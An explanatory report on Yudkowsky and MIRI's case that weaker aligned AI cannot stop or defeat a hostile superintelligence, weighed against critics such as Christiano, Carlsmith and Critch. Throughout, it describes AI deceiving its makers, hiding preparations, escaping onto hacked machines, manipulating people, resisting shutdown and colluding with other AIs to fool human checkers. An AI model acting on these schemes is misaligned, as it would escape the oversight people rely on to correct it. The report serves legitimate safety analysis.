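# Yudkowsky and MIRI on why weaker aligned AI cannot defend against superintelligence

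## The hope of defence by weaker AI, and who rejects it

Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans in every kind of mental work, including science, strategy and persuasion. Nobody has built it yet, but some researchers expect that somebody will, and fear that it will threaten human survival. This raises the question of whether weaker AI that people have good reason to trust could protect the world from it.

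People who think weaker AI can defend against superintelligence usually have one of two plans in mind. In the first, prevention, trustworthy AI helps people stop anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence, perhaps by detecting secret projects or disabling their chips. In the second, resistance, somebody builds the dangerous system anyway, and weaker AIs withstand it by repairing the software it attacks, watching for the weapons it designs and outnumbering it. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, separates the two tasks in much the same way and doubts that well-behaved AIs would succeed at resistance in many scenarios. Prevention fails if a single project slips through, while resistance has to hold against an opponent more capable than any of the defenders for as long as that opponent is running.

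The hope of defence has some well-known advocates. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has become associated with the idea of "good AI" stopping "bad AI", which *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* discusses. Vitalik Buterin's programme of defensive acceleration would speed up protective technologies ahead of those that help attackers. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that billions of highly competent AI agents could already be at work when a superintelligence appears, and that it might struggle to defeat them all.

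Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reject both plans and conclude that governments must halt frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022) is the fullest early statement of their case. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI with the breadth of a human mind.

### Yudkowsky and MIRI

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its purpose then was nearly the opposite of its present one. "The Institute was founded to accelerate toward artificial intelligence," its director Luke Muehlhauser recalled in a profile by the Future of Life Institute (2015). By 2003, according to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky had realised that giving a smarter-than-human AI the right values was a problem in itself, and the institute turned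 most of its research to what people now call alignment, which means making an AI reliably pursue what its makers intend. His blog posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI led to LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate covered in this report has taken place.

The people who reject defence by trustworthy AI spent most of two decades trying to work out how to build it. MIRI took its present name in 2013 and worked for years on the mathematical foundations of alignment. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their research, or anyone else's, would succeed in time. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made their case to a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

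### Why they expect hostility by default

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like present methods. The reasoning starts from two ideas that are assumed in the 2022 list and stated explicitly in MIRI's edition of it.

The first idea, the orthogonality thesis, is that a mind can in principle apply any amount of intelligence to almost any goal, so a very capable AI won't necessarily be kind. This is only a claim about what is possible. To argue that AI is dangerous, Yudkowsky and Soares also need a reason to think real training will miss its target, and they find one in how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in a new setting. Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite comparison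 is with evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction but left them craving ice cream.

The second idea is instrumental convergence, which holds that certain intermediate aims will help an agent whatever its final goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the book's online supplement, compares these aims to fuel, which drivers need for nearly any destination. For a superintelligence, the aims are survival, resources, better technology and freedom from interference. None of this requires malice. The standard example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Humans are made of atoms it could use, and they might switch it off.

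For an AI with goals of its own, one of these convergent aims would be to keep humans from creating other superintelligences, since a rival might force it to share resources or destroy it. The supplement describes this as urgent because the AI does not control when a rival will arrive. The AI therefore has a motive to act before any defenders are ready, and to hide its preparations until it can.

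LeCun (2019) disputed the premise in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, arguing that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate. But the argument from convergence does not depend on instinct. An AI pursuing a goal in the world has a reason to keep running because it cannot achieve that goal once somebody shuts it down. LeCun's point works better as a doubt about whether trained systems will have far-reaching goals of their own.

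The philosophers Müller and Cannon attacked the other half in 2021, arguing that the standard argument shifts between two meanings of "intelligence", which can be either skill at reaching a given goal or a more general ability that might also include examining the goal itself. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström replied that the argument survives the distinction. It seems to, because a mind that re-examines its goals must judge them by some standard, and that standard might not favour humans.

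The comparison with evolution is the weaker part of the argument. AI companies can pause training to check progress, try out clever test cases and make changes. Kraus notes that no engineer did this with natural selection. How much such oversight helps depends on whether tests can reveal a bad goal while there is still time to fix it.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky answers that tests on weaker systems cannot cover the first critical try, which is the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everyone. Nobody can correct a mistake made on that try. He grants that developers can learn all sorts of things from weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot learn from a fatal error in a strong one, and he thinks practically all of the danger lies there. The try could happen without anyone announcing or noticing it. In his view, an AI has reached the dangerous level if it could break out onto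 the internet and build something smarter than itself on hacked machines, or if it could manipulate the people it exchanges messages with.

Most engineers can try again after a failure. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) looks for closer parallels to artificial superintelligence (ASI) among space probes. NASA designed the Viking 1 lander on Mars to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers could repair it from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained the contact it needed to correct the mistake.

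The Mars Observer failed in a different way. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve and collected in the feed lines over eleven months without gravity. No ground test had reproduced those conditions. NASA understood the relevant physics far better than anyone understands the inner workings of a large AI model.

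AI poses a further difficulty because an intelligent system, unlike a leaky valve, can take into account whether it would gain by misbehaving. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. The same person may repay the ten dollars and steal the billion, because only the larger sum is worth stealing.

Critics mostly accept that there will be a first critical try, but they dispute how much people can learn before it. In his reply to the 2022 list, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often moves from "you must get it right on the first critical try" to "you cannot learn anything from experiments beforehand". The list's own wording does not go that far. Readers quoted Christiano's reply at length in the comments on *Irretrievability*, and several commenters settled on a better statement of the dispute,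 which is whether people will learn *enough*. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, makes the related point that humans sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in settings that resemble the real one closely enough. The claim that AI offers no such settings is separate and needs its own argument.

In the discussion beneath *The Problem* on LessWrong, Yudkowsky and Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who works on keeping untrusted AI under control, argued about whether experience with safe AI would carry over to dangerous AI. Yudkowsky compared the problem to a city raising a dragon. However much its keepers learn from the harmless infant, those lessons have to carry over correctly, in one try, to an animal that can burn the city down, whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow. Shlegeris agreed that the two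 situations differ but denied that the difference alone makes failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky replied by supposing, for illustration, that two dozen things change between the safe regime and the lethal one. If observant developers see early signs of twelve and foresee six more, they still miss six.

Shlegeris has the stronger argument here, since the figures are invented and the conclusion depends on which things change. But he also said what case would worry him most: an AI already working against its makers, so that whether they see a problem is linked to whether its takeover would succeed. The ten-dollar loan example describes the same problem. The two men agree more about what would make testing fail than about how likely it is to fail.

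The speed of AI progress also matters, even if it does not remove the threshold, because trustworthy weaker AI would have to do its work while AI is at about the human level. *The Problem* stresses how quickly machines have passed that level in some domains. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, went from no knowledge of the game to beating any human in three days. One critic in the same discussion replied that moving from competence to clear superiority had taken far longer in chess, mathematics and programming. The critic guessed that three years with AI at about the human level would make a takeover about three times less likely.

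A balance of power might remove the critical try altogether, and Carlsmith thinks people should attempt something like it by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could ever take over. He acknowledges that holding one superintelligence in check will probably require other powerful AIs, and that together those AIs may be able to take over even if none could alone. Safety would then depend on whether they choose to cooperate against humans. Yudkowsky argues that a scheme for having superintelligences police one another is itself the single try, because everyone dies if it fails.

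### Harmless because weak, harmless because aligned

The list calls a system "passively safe" when, like a sponge, it lacks the ability to do great harm, whatever its goals. An aligned system could do great damage but reliably does not. The list compares it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its operators maintain the design properties that prevent a meltdown.

An AI can have either of these properties without the other. A weak AI with bad goals harms hardly anyone, and a powerful AI with good goals might harm nobody either. Weak AIs with good and bad goals can look the same from the outside, because both may have clean records. The list adds that an AI which understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive people, so past a certain level of ability a good record is even weaker evidence of good goals.

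People who speak of "AI we can trust" often don't say whether they trust it because it is weak or because it is aligned, and the difference matters if the AI is meant for defence. If they trust it because it is weak, each increase in its power, or in its access to networks, laboratories and weapons, gives them less reason to trust it. If they trust it because it is aligned, the trust can survive the increase only if the alignment does too, so they still have to get alignment right on the first critical try. Yudkowsky claims that no AI weak enough to be passively safe is strong enough to stop others from building dangerous AI, which does not require weak, well-behaved AI to be impossible.

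Carlsmith's proposal suggests one qualification, which is that the harm a system can do depends partly on its surroundings. An AI that could wreck a world with poor computer security might be passively safe in a world with good security, so better defences would raise how capable an AI could be while remaining passively safe. How far they could raise that level is an open question, but according to the list, they would hardly help against anything substantially smarter than humans.

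### What the 2022 list does and does not claim

Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that could carry out one decisive feat of engineering with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. This is a much lower standard than proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly, which readers often think he demands. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he writes in the list. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from near-certain extinction to anything better, and that a developer who had come that far could probably bring the risk below five per cent with slightly more effort.

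Yudkowsky's standard is too low for him to be fairly called a perfectionist. It also makes his pessimism a bolder claim, because he has to argue that even this standard can't be met on the present course.

In the list, Yudkowsky accepts that alignment is possible. He writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, and that the ideas in it might be quite simple. He gives an example from machine learning. For decades, most neural networks used the sigmoid, a function that transmits training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers then adopted a function that just replaces negative numbers with zero, and it works much better. He thinks ordinary science would find similarly simple ideas for alignment if it had a century and unlimited retries.

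According to the list, alignment must be solved within a time limit and without retries. Two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, and alignment has to work on the first critical try. Yudkowsky writes that either constraint alone would be terrifying by historical standards, and that both apply together. The central claim is therefore about timing and method, so faster progress in alignment or slower progress towards dangerous AI would be evidence against it.

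The main texts are *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022); the TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (March 2023); *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024); *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025); and Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026) and *Irretrievability* (May 2026).

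## The argument that no safe, weak AI can stop others from building a dangerous one

If a careful company builds an AI that is harmless because it is weak, its rivals can still build a dangerous one. In points 4 and 5 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky argues that they soon will, because GPUs, the chips that run most AI, are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Because the share of the world's computing power needed to build a system that destroys the world shrinks over time, he forecasts that five more actors will be able to build one within two years. If the largest companies all held back, they would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

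Yudkowsky's usual example of a careless rival is Facebook AI Research, whose leaders he accused of openly disdaining talk of AI safety. People often ask him why developers don't use AI only for some task that seems safe. Sometimes he answers that the task takes more powerful thinking than it appears to, but more often that doing it won't prevent Facebook from destroying the world six months later.

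Yudkowsky does not show how he arrived at two years or five actors, but rivals may not need to do the research themselves. Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, raised this problem in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He sees a good chance that a very powerful AI would leak or be stolen if a leading company built it and delayed its release for safety reasons.

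Point 6 follows from this. While few actors have such an AI, one of them has to use it for a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky had made the same case nine months earlier in a Discord conversation with the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, the first in a series that MIRI published. He estimated that, in the best case, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a very few actors had AGI and could choose not to scale it up to a lethal level. Once too many others had the code, he argued, somebody would scale it that far, so an actor had to "flip the gameboard" before then.

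His example in both texts is using molecule-sized, self-replicating machines to destroy every GPU in the world. He does not propose doing this, because the machines would have to find chips in the open world without harming anything else, which would make them needlessly difficult to align. In 2021 he said he had an easier act in mind but did not name it because it was also outside the range of policies that people consider acceptable to discuss.

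Yudkowsky uses the example to illustrate how much power a pivotal act takes and to test alignment proposals. He asks how a proposed method would apply to an AI system able to shut down every GPU in the world. He says many clever-sounding methods fail this test because the system is either too weak to shut down the GPUs or no longer easy to align.

Yudkowsky calls his example of burning all GPUs a mild overestimate of the power needed to stop others from building a dangerous AI, but it may be an underestimate. As one reader of the debate remarked, factories would make new GPUs. Whoever burned the old ones would have to keep stopping production, despite opposition from governments that now regarded them as an enemy.

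However, the example assumes that a lone developer acts by force. A government could restrict powerful computers by law without any superhuman engineering. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) thinks such a policy would be an unusual success by historical standards, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is. He adds that a company powerful enough to burn every GPU could also dictate a new world order, and that states would correctly see the company as a threat to their existence.

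### Three levels of ability

Point 7 states that there is no weak pivotal act, meaning an act that would stop all rivals from building a dangerous AI, that people can't do now, and that an AI could do while remaining passively safe. If people could already stop the rivals, perhaps through a treaty, they wouldn't need to wait for AI. If stopping them takes more ability than a passively safe AI can have, only an AI that could do great harm can do it, and somebody has to align that AI first. Yudkowsky believes that stopping them is beyond both what people can do now and what a passively safe AI could do.

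Yudkowsky has a fair argument that P is higher than H. The rivals don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. An AI that makes the difference must therefore work out things that its owners were not close to working out. But this doesn't show that the AI would be dangerous, since a chess program finds moves that no human would find without threatening anyone.

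Yudkowsky accepted something like this in 2021. He imagined aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement in number theory. Developers could then try to build a shallow system that found the proof by memorising a great many patterns, which he thought might save the world. He said he would be "extremely interested" in a real pivotal act that needed only theorems, but he knew of none.

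Two of his other points explain why it would be hard to find an AI that is both harmless and useful enough. Point 8 is that an AI that learns one skill also gains related ones, so an AI that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Point 11 is that developers can give a system millions of cheap, safe attempts at some tasks, but they can't let it fail a thousand times at burning all GPUs, because people will notice. The system therefore has to succeed at something far removed from its training, and Yudkowsky thinks an AI that general is no longer weak enough to be safe.

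Christiano objects that early powerful AIs will probably carry out large technical projects by combining skills they learned on smaller tasks with quick feedback, in collaborations that at first include many humans. One commenter on his reply read point 11 as already covering this objection. On that reading, training on small tasks produces either a system too weak for the project or a general intelligence that kills people once they set it to work. Who is right depends on whether a project made of small, testable pieces still needs one system that understands the whole, and neither shows whether it does.

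Yudkowsky's flat denial that a weak pivotal act exists therefore rests heavily on the fact that people in his community looked for one for years and didn't find it. Their failure is some evidence that none exists, but they were a small group, and they searched before the AIs in question existed.

### Plans that people could check first

In point 30, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that an AI would be safer if it only wrote plans and people checked them before acting. He argues that a plan that achieves something people could not achieve by themselves uses facts about the world that they don't know, so they can't work out all its results. If they can fully understand what an AI's plan will do, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field. He counts a plan that humans can check and then use to save the world as another weak pivotal act that does not exist.

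Christiano considers this probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in virtually every field of research checking work is much easier than producing it. He is right about mathematics. Software can check a formal proof that its users could never have found, and the bargain with the aliens depends on this. But a plan for acting on the world can't be checked that way, and its author may be hiding something. Yudkowsky compares that author to a person who is as clever as the checker and is trying to fool them. Point 30 is too sweeping as a rule about all plans, but it is persuasive where nobody can test the effects in advance.

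Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AIs on work that people can't fully judge. Yudkowsky debated it in August 2026 with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organisation Resolution. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be more or less beyond current human institutions, and gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records that Irving signalled strong disagreement.

### Strong enough to act, and aligned

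Point 7 rules out only AI that is safe because it is weak. An aligned AI of middling strength could still perform a pivotal act, though its builders would have to run it at a level of ability where it could kill everybody (point 9). Yudkowsky's argument that nobody will build one in time depends on points 10 to 15, where he claims that alignment achieved at safe levels of ability will fail at dangerous ones.

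Since nobody can correct a fatal mistake, developers have to train an AI while it is passively safe and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous conditions (point 10). But a more intelligent system has new options, both in the world and in its own thinking, so new problems can appear and old ones can return after being fixed (point 12).

One of those problems is that an AI may deliberately behave well to deceive its makers. In point 13, Yudkowsky guesses, for lack of better information, that about half of the problems appear before this one. If so, around half would first arise in systems that may already be deceiving their makers.

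In point 14, Yudkowsky adds that some problems may arise only when an AI sees a real chance of defeating its creators. Developers can imitate that situation in a toy setting and train the AI not to take the chance, but he expects this training to fail in a mind that thinks very different thoughts. In point 15, he argues that an AI's abilities may grow so fast that many safeguards fail at once. He cites human history, in which a quick burst of technology that included contraception turned people away from what evolution had selected them for, long after farming began.

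Christiano denies that developers need to make a great leap, because he thinks they can keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases. He also has a good answer to the counting argument in point 13. Researchers can study deception in advance, and if they fail to solve it, everyone dies regardless of how many other problems there are. If they solve it, they can see the other problems and work on them, so the number of those problems adds little to the risk. This assumes that researchers can tell when they have solved deception.

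Gradual training does not answer point 14 either, because there is still a first critical try even if an AI's ability grows smoothly. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the situations in which rogue behaviour could succeed "dangerous inputs". His plan starts with AIs that follow instructions on safe inputs and must then get them to behave well on dangerous ones. He and Yudkowsky both think this second step is necessary, but Carlsmith is more hopeful about it.

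Current models don't settle the question. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Points 12 to 14 are hard to test because they allow for current models being aligned and later ones being dangerous. Christiano complains that nobody can judge Yudkowsky's record because his predictions tend to apply only at some later stage.

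### Many modest contributions

Christiano thinks the concept of a pivotal act is misguided. In his view, aligned AIs can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy", the unused opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. These contributions can shorten the period of risk even if none of them is decisive.

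An invented example shows how much the length of that period matters. Suppose that six actors, the leader and five followers, each independently have a 10% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of no disaster in one year is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Over ten years it is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. Now suppose that defensive AI halves each actor's yearly chance to 5%.

| Length of dangerous period | Risk at 10% per actor per year | Risk at 5% per actor per year | Gain in chance of survival |
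|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 46.9% | 26.5% | 20.4 points |
| 2 years | 71.8% | 46.0% | 25.8 points |
| 5 years | 95.8% | 78.5% | 17.2 points |
| 10 years | 99.8% | 95.4% | 4.4 points |

Over ten years the halving achieves little, which is why Yudkowsky dismisses measures that only reduce the risk. Over one or two years it prevents disaster in a fifth to a quarter of cases. The assumption that the actors' risks are independent also favours his argument. If all six use the same methods and would succeed or fail together, they count as one actor, and the halving cuts the ten-year risk from 65% to 40%.

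But something has to end the dangerous period for every actor, including the careless ones, and better alignment research protects people only from developers who use it. The modest contributions Christiano describes could shorten the period by persuading governments to act or by leaving a rogue AI less room to grow, but Yudkowsky could fairly ask whether any of them would stop every developer from building a dangerous AI.

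Christiano now thinks there is very little time for any of this. He told Patel that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow, and that the risk of an AI takeover in that year was nearer 10% than 1%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his message as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. Christiano wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He doesn't think any single current approach to alignment has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AIs will find the solution as they take over AI research, and he wants people to give them more time to do so.

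The researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists and concludes that no single institution should attempt a strong one. He would rather have many states and companies each do part of the work. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI.

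Critch also thinks that merely planning a unilateral act does harm, as he had argued two months earlier in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). Staff change jobs, so rivals will learn that a company means to destroy their hardware. They will fear for their own safety, race harder and take more risks. The company also has to hire people who will tolerate such a plan, and those people will find it hard to trust outsiders or one another. Critch wants companies instead to show influential outsiders what their AI can do and enlist their support for regulation.

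Yudkowsky asked in reply what "way more secure" meant, who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are. Other readers doubted that demonstrations would persuade governments to act, since governments had not banned gain-of-function research, the deliberate enhancement of viruses, despite its alarming results. These replies weaken the case for the immune system as a plan, because it has to stop the same rivals and takes just as much power. They don't affect Critch's point about fear and racing, which holds even if regulation fails.

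Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, prefers the term "AI defense system" because it leaves open what form the defence takes. Somebody still has to align an AI capable enough to be part of such a system. Kosoy traces much of the disagreement over pivotal acts to different expectations about how fast AI will advance. If one actor's AI leaps far ahead of the others, its actions will determine the future, but if many actors advance gradually, there may never be a moment when a single act could decide it.

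### AI that does alignment research

Ngo suggested in 2021 that the pivotal act could be making progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought almost anything else would be safer, because an AI that solved alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in tremendous detail. He ranked both as more dangerous than engineering molecular machines. The ranking looks doubtful for code, since Christiano now describes AI development as increasingly automated, although no AI can yet build such machines. Still, automating parts of AI development is much less than solving alignment.

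Joe Rogero of MIRI took up the question in October 2025, criticizing a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to get useful work from AIs that people can't trust. Greenblatt had imagined AIs that outdo the best human experts in AI research, safety research and philosophy, and are aligned well enough for people to hand the work over to them.

Rogero answered that AIs this capable might be able to take over the world. They would also spend years of subjective time thinking about the deep motives of AIs, so they would notice that their own goals differed from their makers'. An AI able to solve alignment but unable to rebel would have to fall within a narrow band of ability, if such a band exists. He doubted that developers could build an AI within that band using present tools, and he expected companies to go straight past it.

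Greenblatt granted that such AIs, if misaligned, could take over if people deferred to them, almost by definition. He did not claim that they would be passively safe, so point 7 does not apply to his proposal. He asked why Rogero assumed that they would be misaligned. Rogero replied that misalignment was part of the premise, because anyone who could make a powerful AI with the right goals would not need it to solve alignment.

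That argument fails if, as Greenblatt thinks, some AIs are easier to align than others. An AI only just capable of taking over the research may be much easier to align than one far beyond human ability. It wouldn't need perfect values, but it would have to avoid scheming and really try to serve people's interests, even on tasks whose results are hard to check. It could then work on aligning somewhat stronger AIs. Weaker AIs under human control could help people reach that point by doing some of the work.

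Rogero's better argument is that nobody knows how to engineer specific goals into any AI, weak or strong. If so, people lack the knowledge they need before the first handover. Greenblatt replies that dedicated effort could substantially improve the odds, though he does not call the present course safe. Kosoy adds that success may be much easier to specify in general AI research than in alignment research, which would make it easier to train AIs for the former. AI could then speed up the dangerous work more than the protective work.

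In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) describes this as a contest between two feedback loops. In one, better AI helps people make AI more capable. In the other, people safely use better AI to advance alignment, judge risks and restrain development, which allows them to use still better AI safely. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or hold it back. Carlsmith expects disaster if only capability research gets a large boost from AI, the alignment problem is fairly hard, and nobody slows down much.

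Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs can radically improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people take. Besides doing alignment research, such AIs might strengthen computer security, watch for rogue systems and help states negotiate and verify agreements. He calls the combined effect a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". MIRI's leaders, as he understands them, think humans with enhanced intelligence must first make radical progress on alignment, probably during a long global pause.

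Carlsmith is not sure that the sweet spot exists or that people could stay in it for long. If they can restrain development only for a limited time, he sees a case for doing so in the sweet spot, where AI can do useful work in that time. But AIs in the sweet spot would be close to having the option to take over, and they could probably drive rapid progress towards stronger AIs. He accepts that if people plan to race to the brink and stop at the last moment, there is reason to doubt that they will stop.

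## Why they expect defenders to lose to a superintelligence

Yudkowsky expects a hostile superintelligence, once it is running, to defeat the weaker AIs that oppose it, even if those AIs really are aligned, far outnumber it, and work for the people who own the power stations, factories and armies.

### Power outside human infrastructure

In point 2 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky argues that defenders would not keep the advantage they get from making an AI's chips and supplying its electricity. He claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with a reasonably fast connection to the outside world would have little trouble building capabilities that don't depend on human infrastructure. His usual example is self-copying molecular machinery. He offers it as a lower bound, since a superintelligence might find something better, and he thinks detailed physical analysis already indicates that such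 machines are possible. An AI that had built them in secret could kill everybody at the same moment, so there would be no long war in which the defenders' numbers could help them.

Shahin Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that people who predict extinction spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs". Kaveh, a physicist, accepts that superintelligence is possible but doubts that it could get around ordinary physical delays, such as the long time needed to haul enough material to build a machine civilisation. Kaveh also argues that somebody would notice the preparations for an attack on the whole world, and thinks it is a mistake to reason about the physical world from chess, where a player can be sure of losing to a much stronger opponent without knowing how.

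Kaveh's main target is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills the humans who are in its way. Delays would slow that AI down but would hardly stop it while people trusted it and let it build. Freight is also less of an obstacle to machinery that copies itself. Yudkowsky's version is weakest on how quickly the AI could develop such machinery. Analyzing the physics can show that a machine is possible, but not how many experiments it would take to invent. Experiments take time and leave traces that defenders might find.

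### Attacks that defenders would not understand

In point 36, Yudkowsky uses the example of an air conditioner to explain what he means by defeat by "magic". People in the thirteenth century who saw its design would not have understood why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physical laws they did not know. He expects more defeats of this kind in areas that people understand less. A superintelligence might be unable to beat a human at noughts and crosses, because the game is too simple for surprises. But nobody understands the human mind well, and it is prone to optical illusions, hypnosis and mania. He expects a superintelligence to defeat people in this area with strategies they could not follow even as they watched. He concludes that confining an AI works only if the AI is fairly weak, because the people guarding it are not secure themselves.

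The comparison leaves out the defensive AIs. A medieval scholar with an engineer from 1900 at his side would have had the air conditioner explained to him. The outcome therefore depends on how far the attacker is ahead of the best AI on the human side. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes this argument about persuasion in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person helped by an analyser only slightly less intelligent than itself.

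Much depends on what "slightly" means. MIRI points out that AI overtook every human professional at Go within a year. If general ability rose that fast, a defender one year behind would be of little use. Buterin more or less agrees, writing that defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. He wants AI ability to spread widely enough to prevent that, and was still arguing against a closed race in late 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how large the gap will be.

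### Bargains between AIs

If the problem is the gap in capability, several equally powerful AIs might hold one another in check. The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* expresses the hope that a variety of AIs could reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to the book and to Yudkowsky's list, describes how this could fail if the AIs respected such checks among themselves but acted as an unrestrained government towards humans.

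In point 34 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities," Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He thinks they would cooperate with one another but not with humans. The superintelligences could study one another's code to see which of them would keep an agreement. Humans can't do that reliably, so they couldn't take part.

In point 35, he applies this to AIs that people set to check one another. One AI designs molecular machines and secretly wants as many staples as possible. Another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its design, even without knowing what the checker wants. A checker that can verify this commitment has a reason to approve the design.

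Suppose the plot succeeds with probability *p*, and a checker that reports it gets a share *s* of the universe as a reward. A checker that cares only about its expected share will keep quiet if its expected share from the plot, *p*/2, is greater than *s*. If people offer it nothing, any chance of success is enough to keep it quiet. If they promise it a tenth of the universe, the plot needs a better than 20% chance. Rewards for informing could therefore help, but the checker would have to believe the promise, and it can't inspect a government's code to check that the government will keep it.

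None of this works on a checker that is really aligned. Such a checker doesn't want a universe of paperclips, so offering it half of one won't stop it from reporting the design. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on people being unable to tell an aligned checker from one that is waiting for an offer. People could test checkers by planting designs they know to be harmful and seeing which checkers report them, but the test works only as long as the checkers can't recognise the planted designs.

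The bargain also requires more ability than many proposed defenders would have. Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligences cannot verify another mind's commitments, so an AI of roughly human ability could not make this kind of deal with a superintelligence, although the superintelligence might still deceive or persuade it.

### The defender's handicaps

Byrnes gives several reasons to expect even loyal AI defenders to fail. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust a good AI enough to let it act, and it may lack the resources it needs. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would make up for these problems.

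The measures that Byrnes thinks might work are extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, rely on friendly AIs that humans cannot correct or switch off, or build a massive defence system after an AI had already caused a catastrophe. He considers all of these unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AI so aggressively. Their reluctance is reasonable, because if they are wrong about the goals of an AI that nobody can switch off, they will have created the danger they meant to prevent. People restrict defensive AIs for the same reason they find it hard to trust AI checkers, which is that they can't verify the goals of either.

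The law also restricts defenders. A hostile AI can copy itself onto hacked servers, steal money and hire people with it, while a defensive AI has an owner who must answer in court. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2025, considers what a defensive AI could do in various legal roles. An AI working for a security company could protect its clients' machines but do little beyond them. A police AI could act only after a crime and only within its own country, and an army's AI might start a war by acting abroad. Obeying the law brings some advantages, such as public credibility, open access to money and staff, and help from the authorities.

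The same analysis examines the offence-defence balance, or how hard it is to attack compared with defending, field by field. It rates biology as strongly favouring attackers at present, though it describes its ratings as speculative. It also discusses putting aligned AIs into so many jobs that a hostile AI could not earn the resources it needs. But law-abiding AIs would not compete for stolen goods, so the hostile AI could still turn to theft.

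The authors favour several layers of imperfect safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. But an attacker needs to win in only one field if that field is enough for a takeover. Suppose there are four such fields, each with three independent safeguards that stop 70% of attacks. An attack in one field has a 0.3³, or 2.7%, chance of getting past all three. An attacker that tries all four fields has a 1 − 0.973⁴, or about 10%, chance of succeeding in at least one. If it can repeat the whole attempt ten times, its chance rises to about two thirds.

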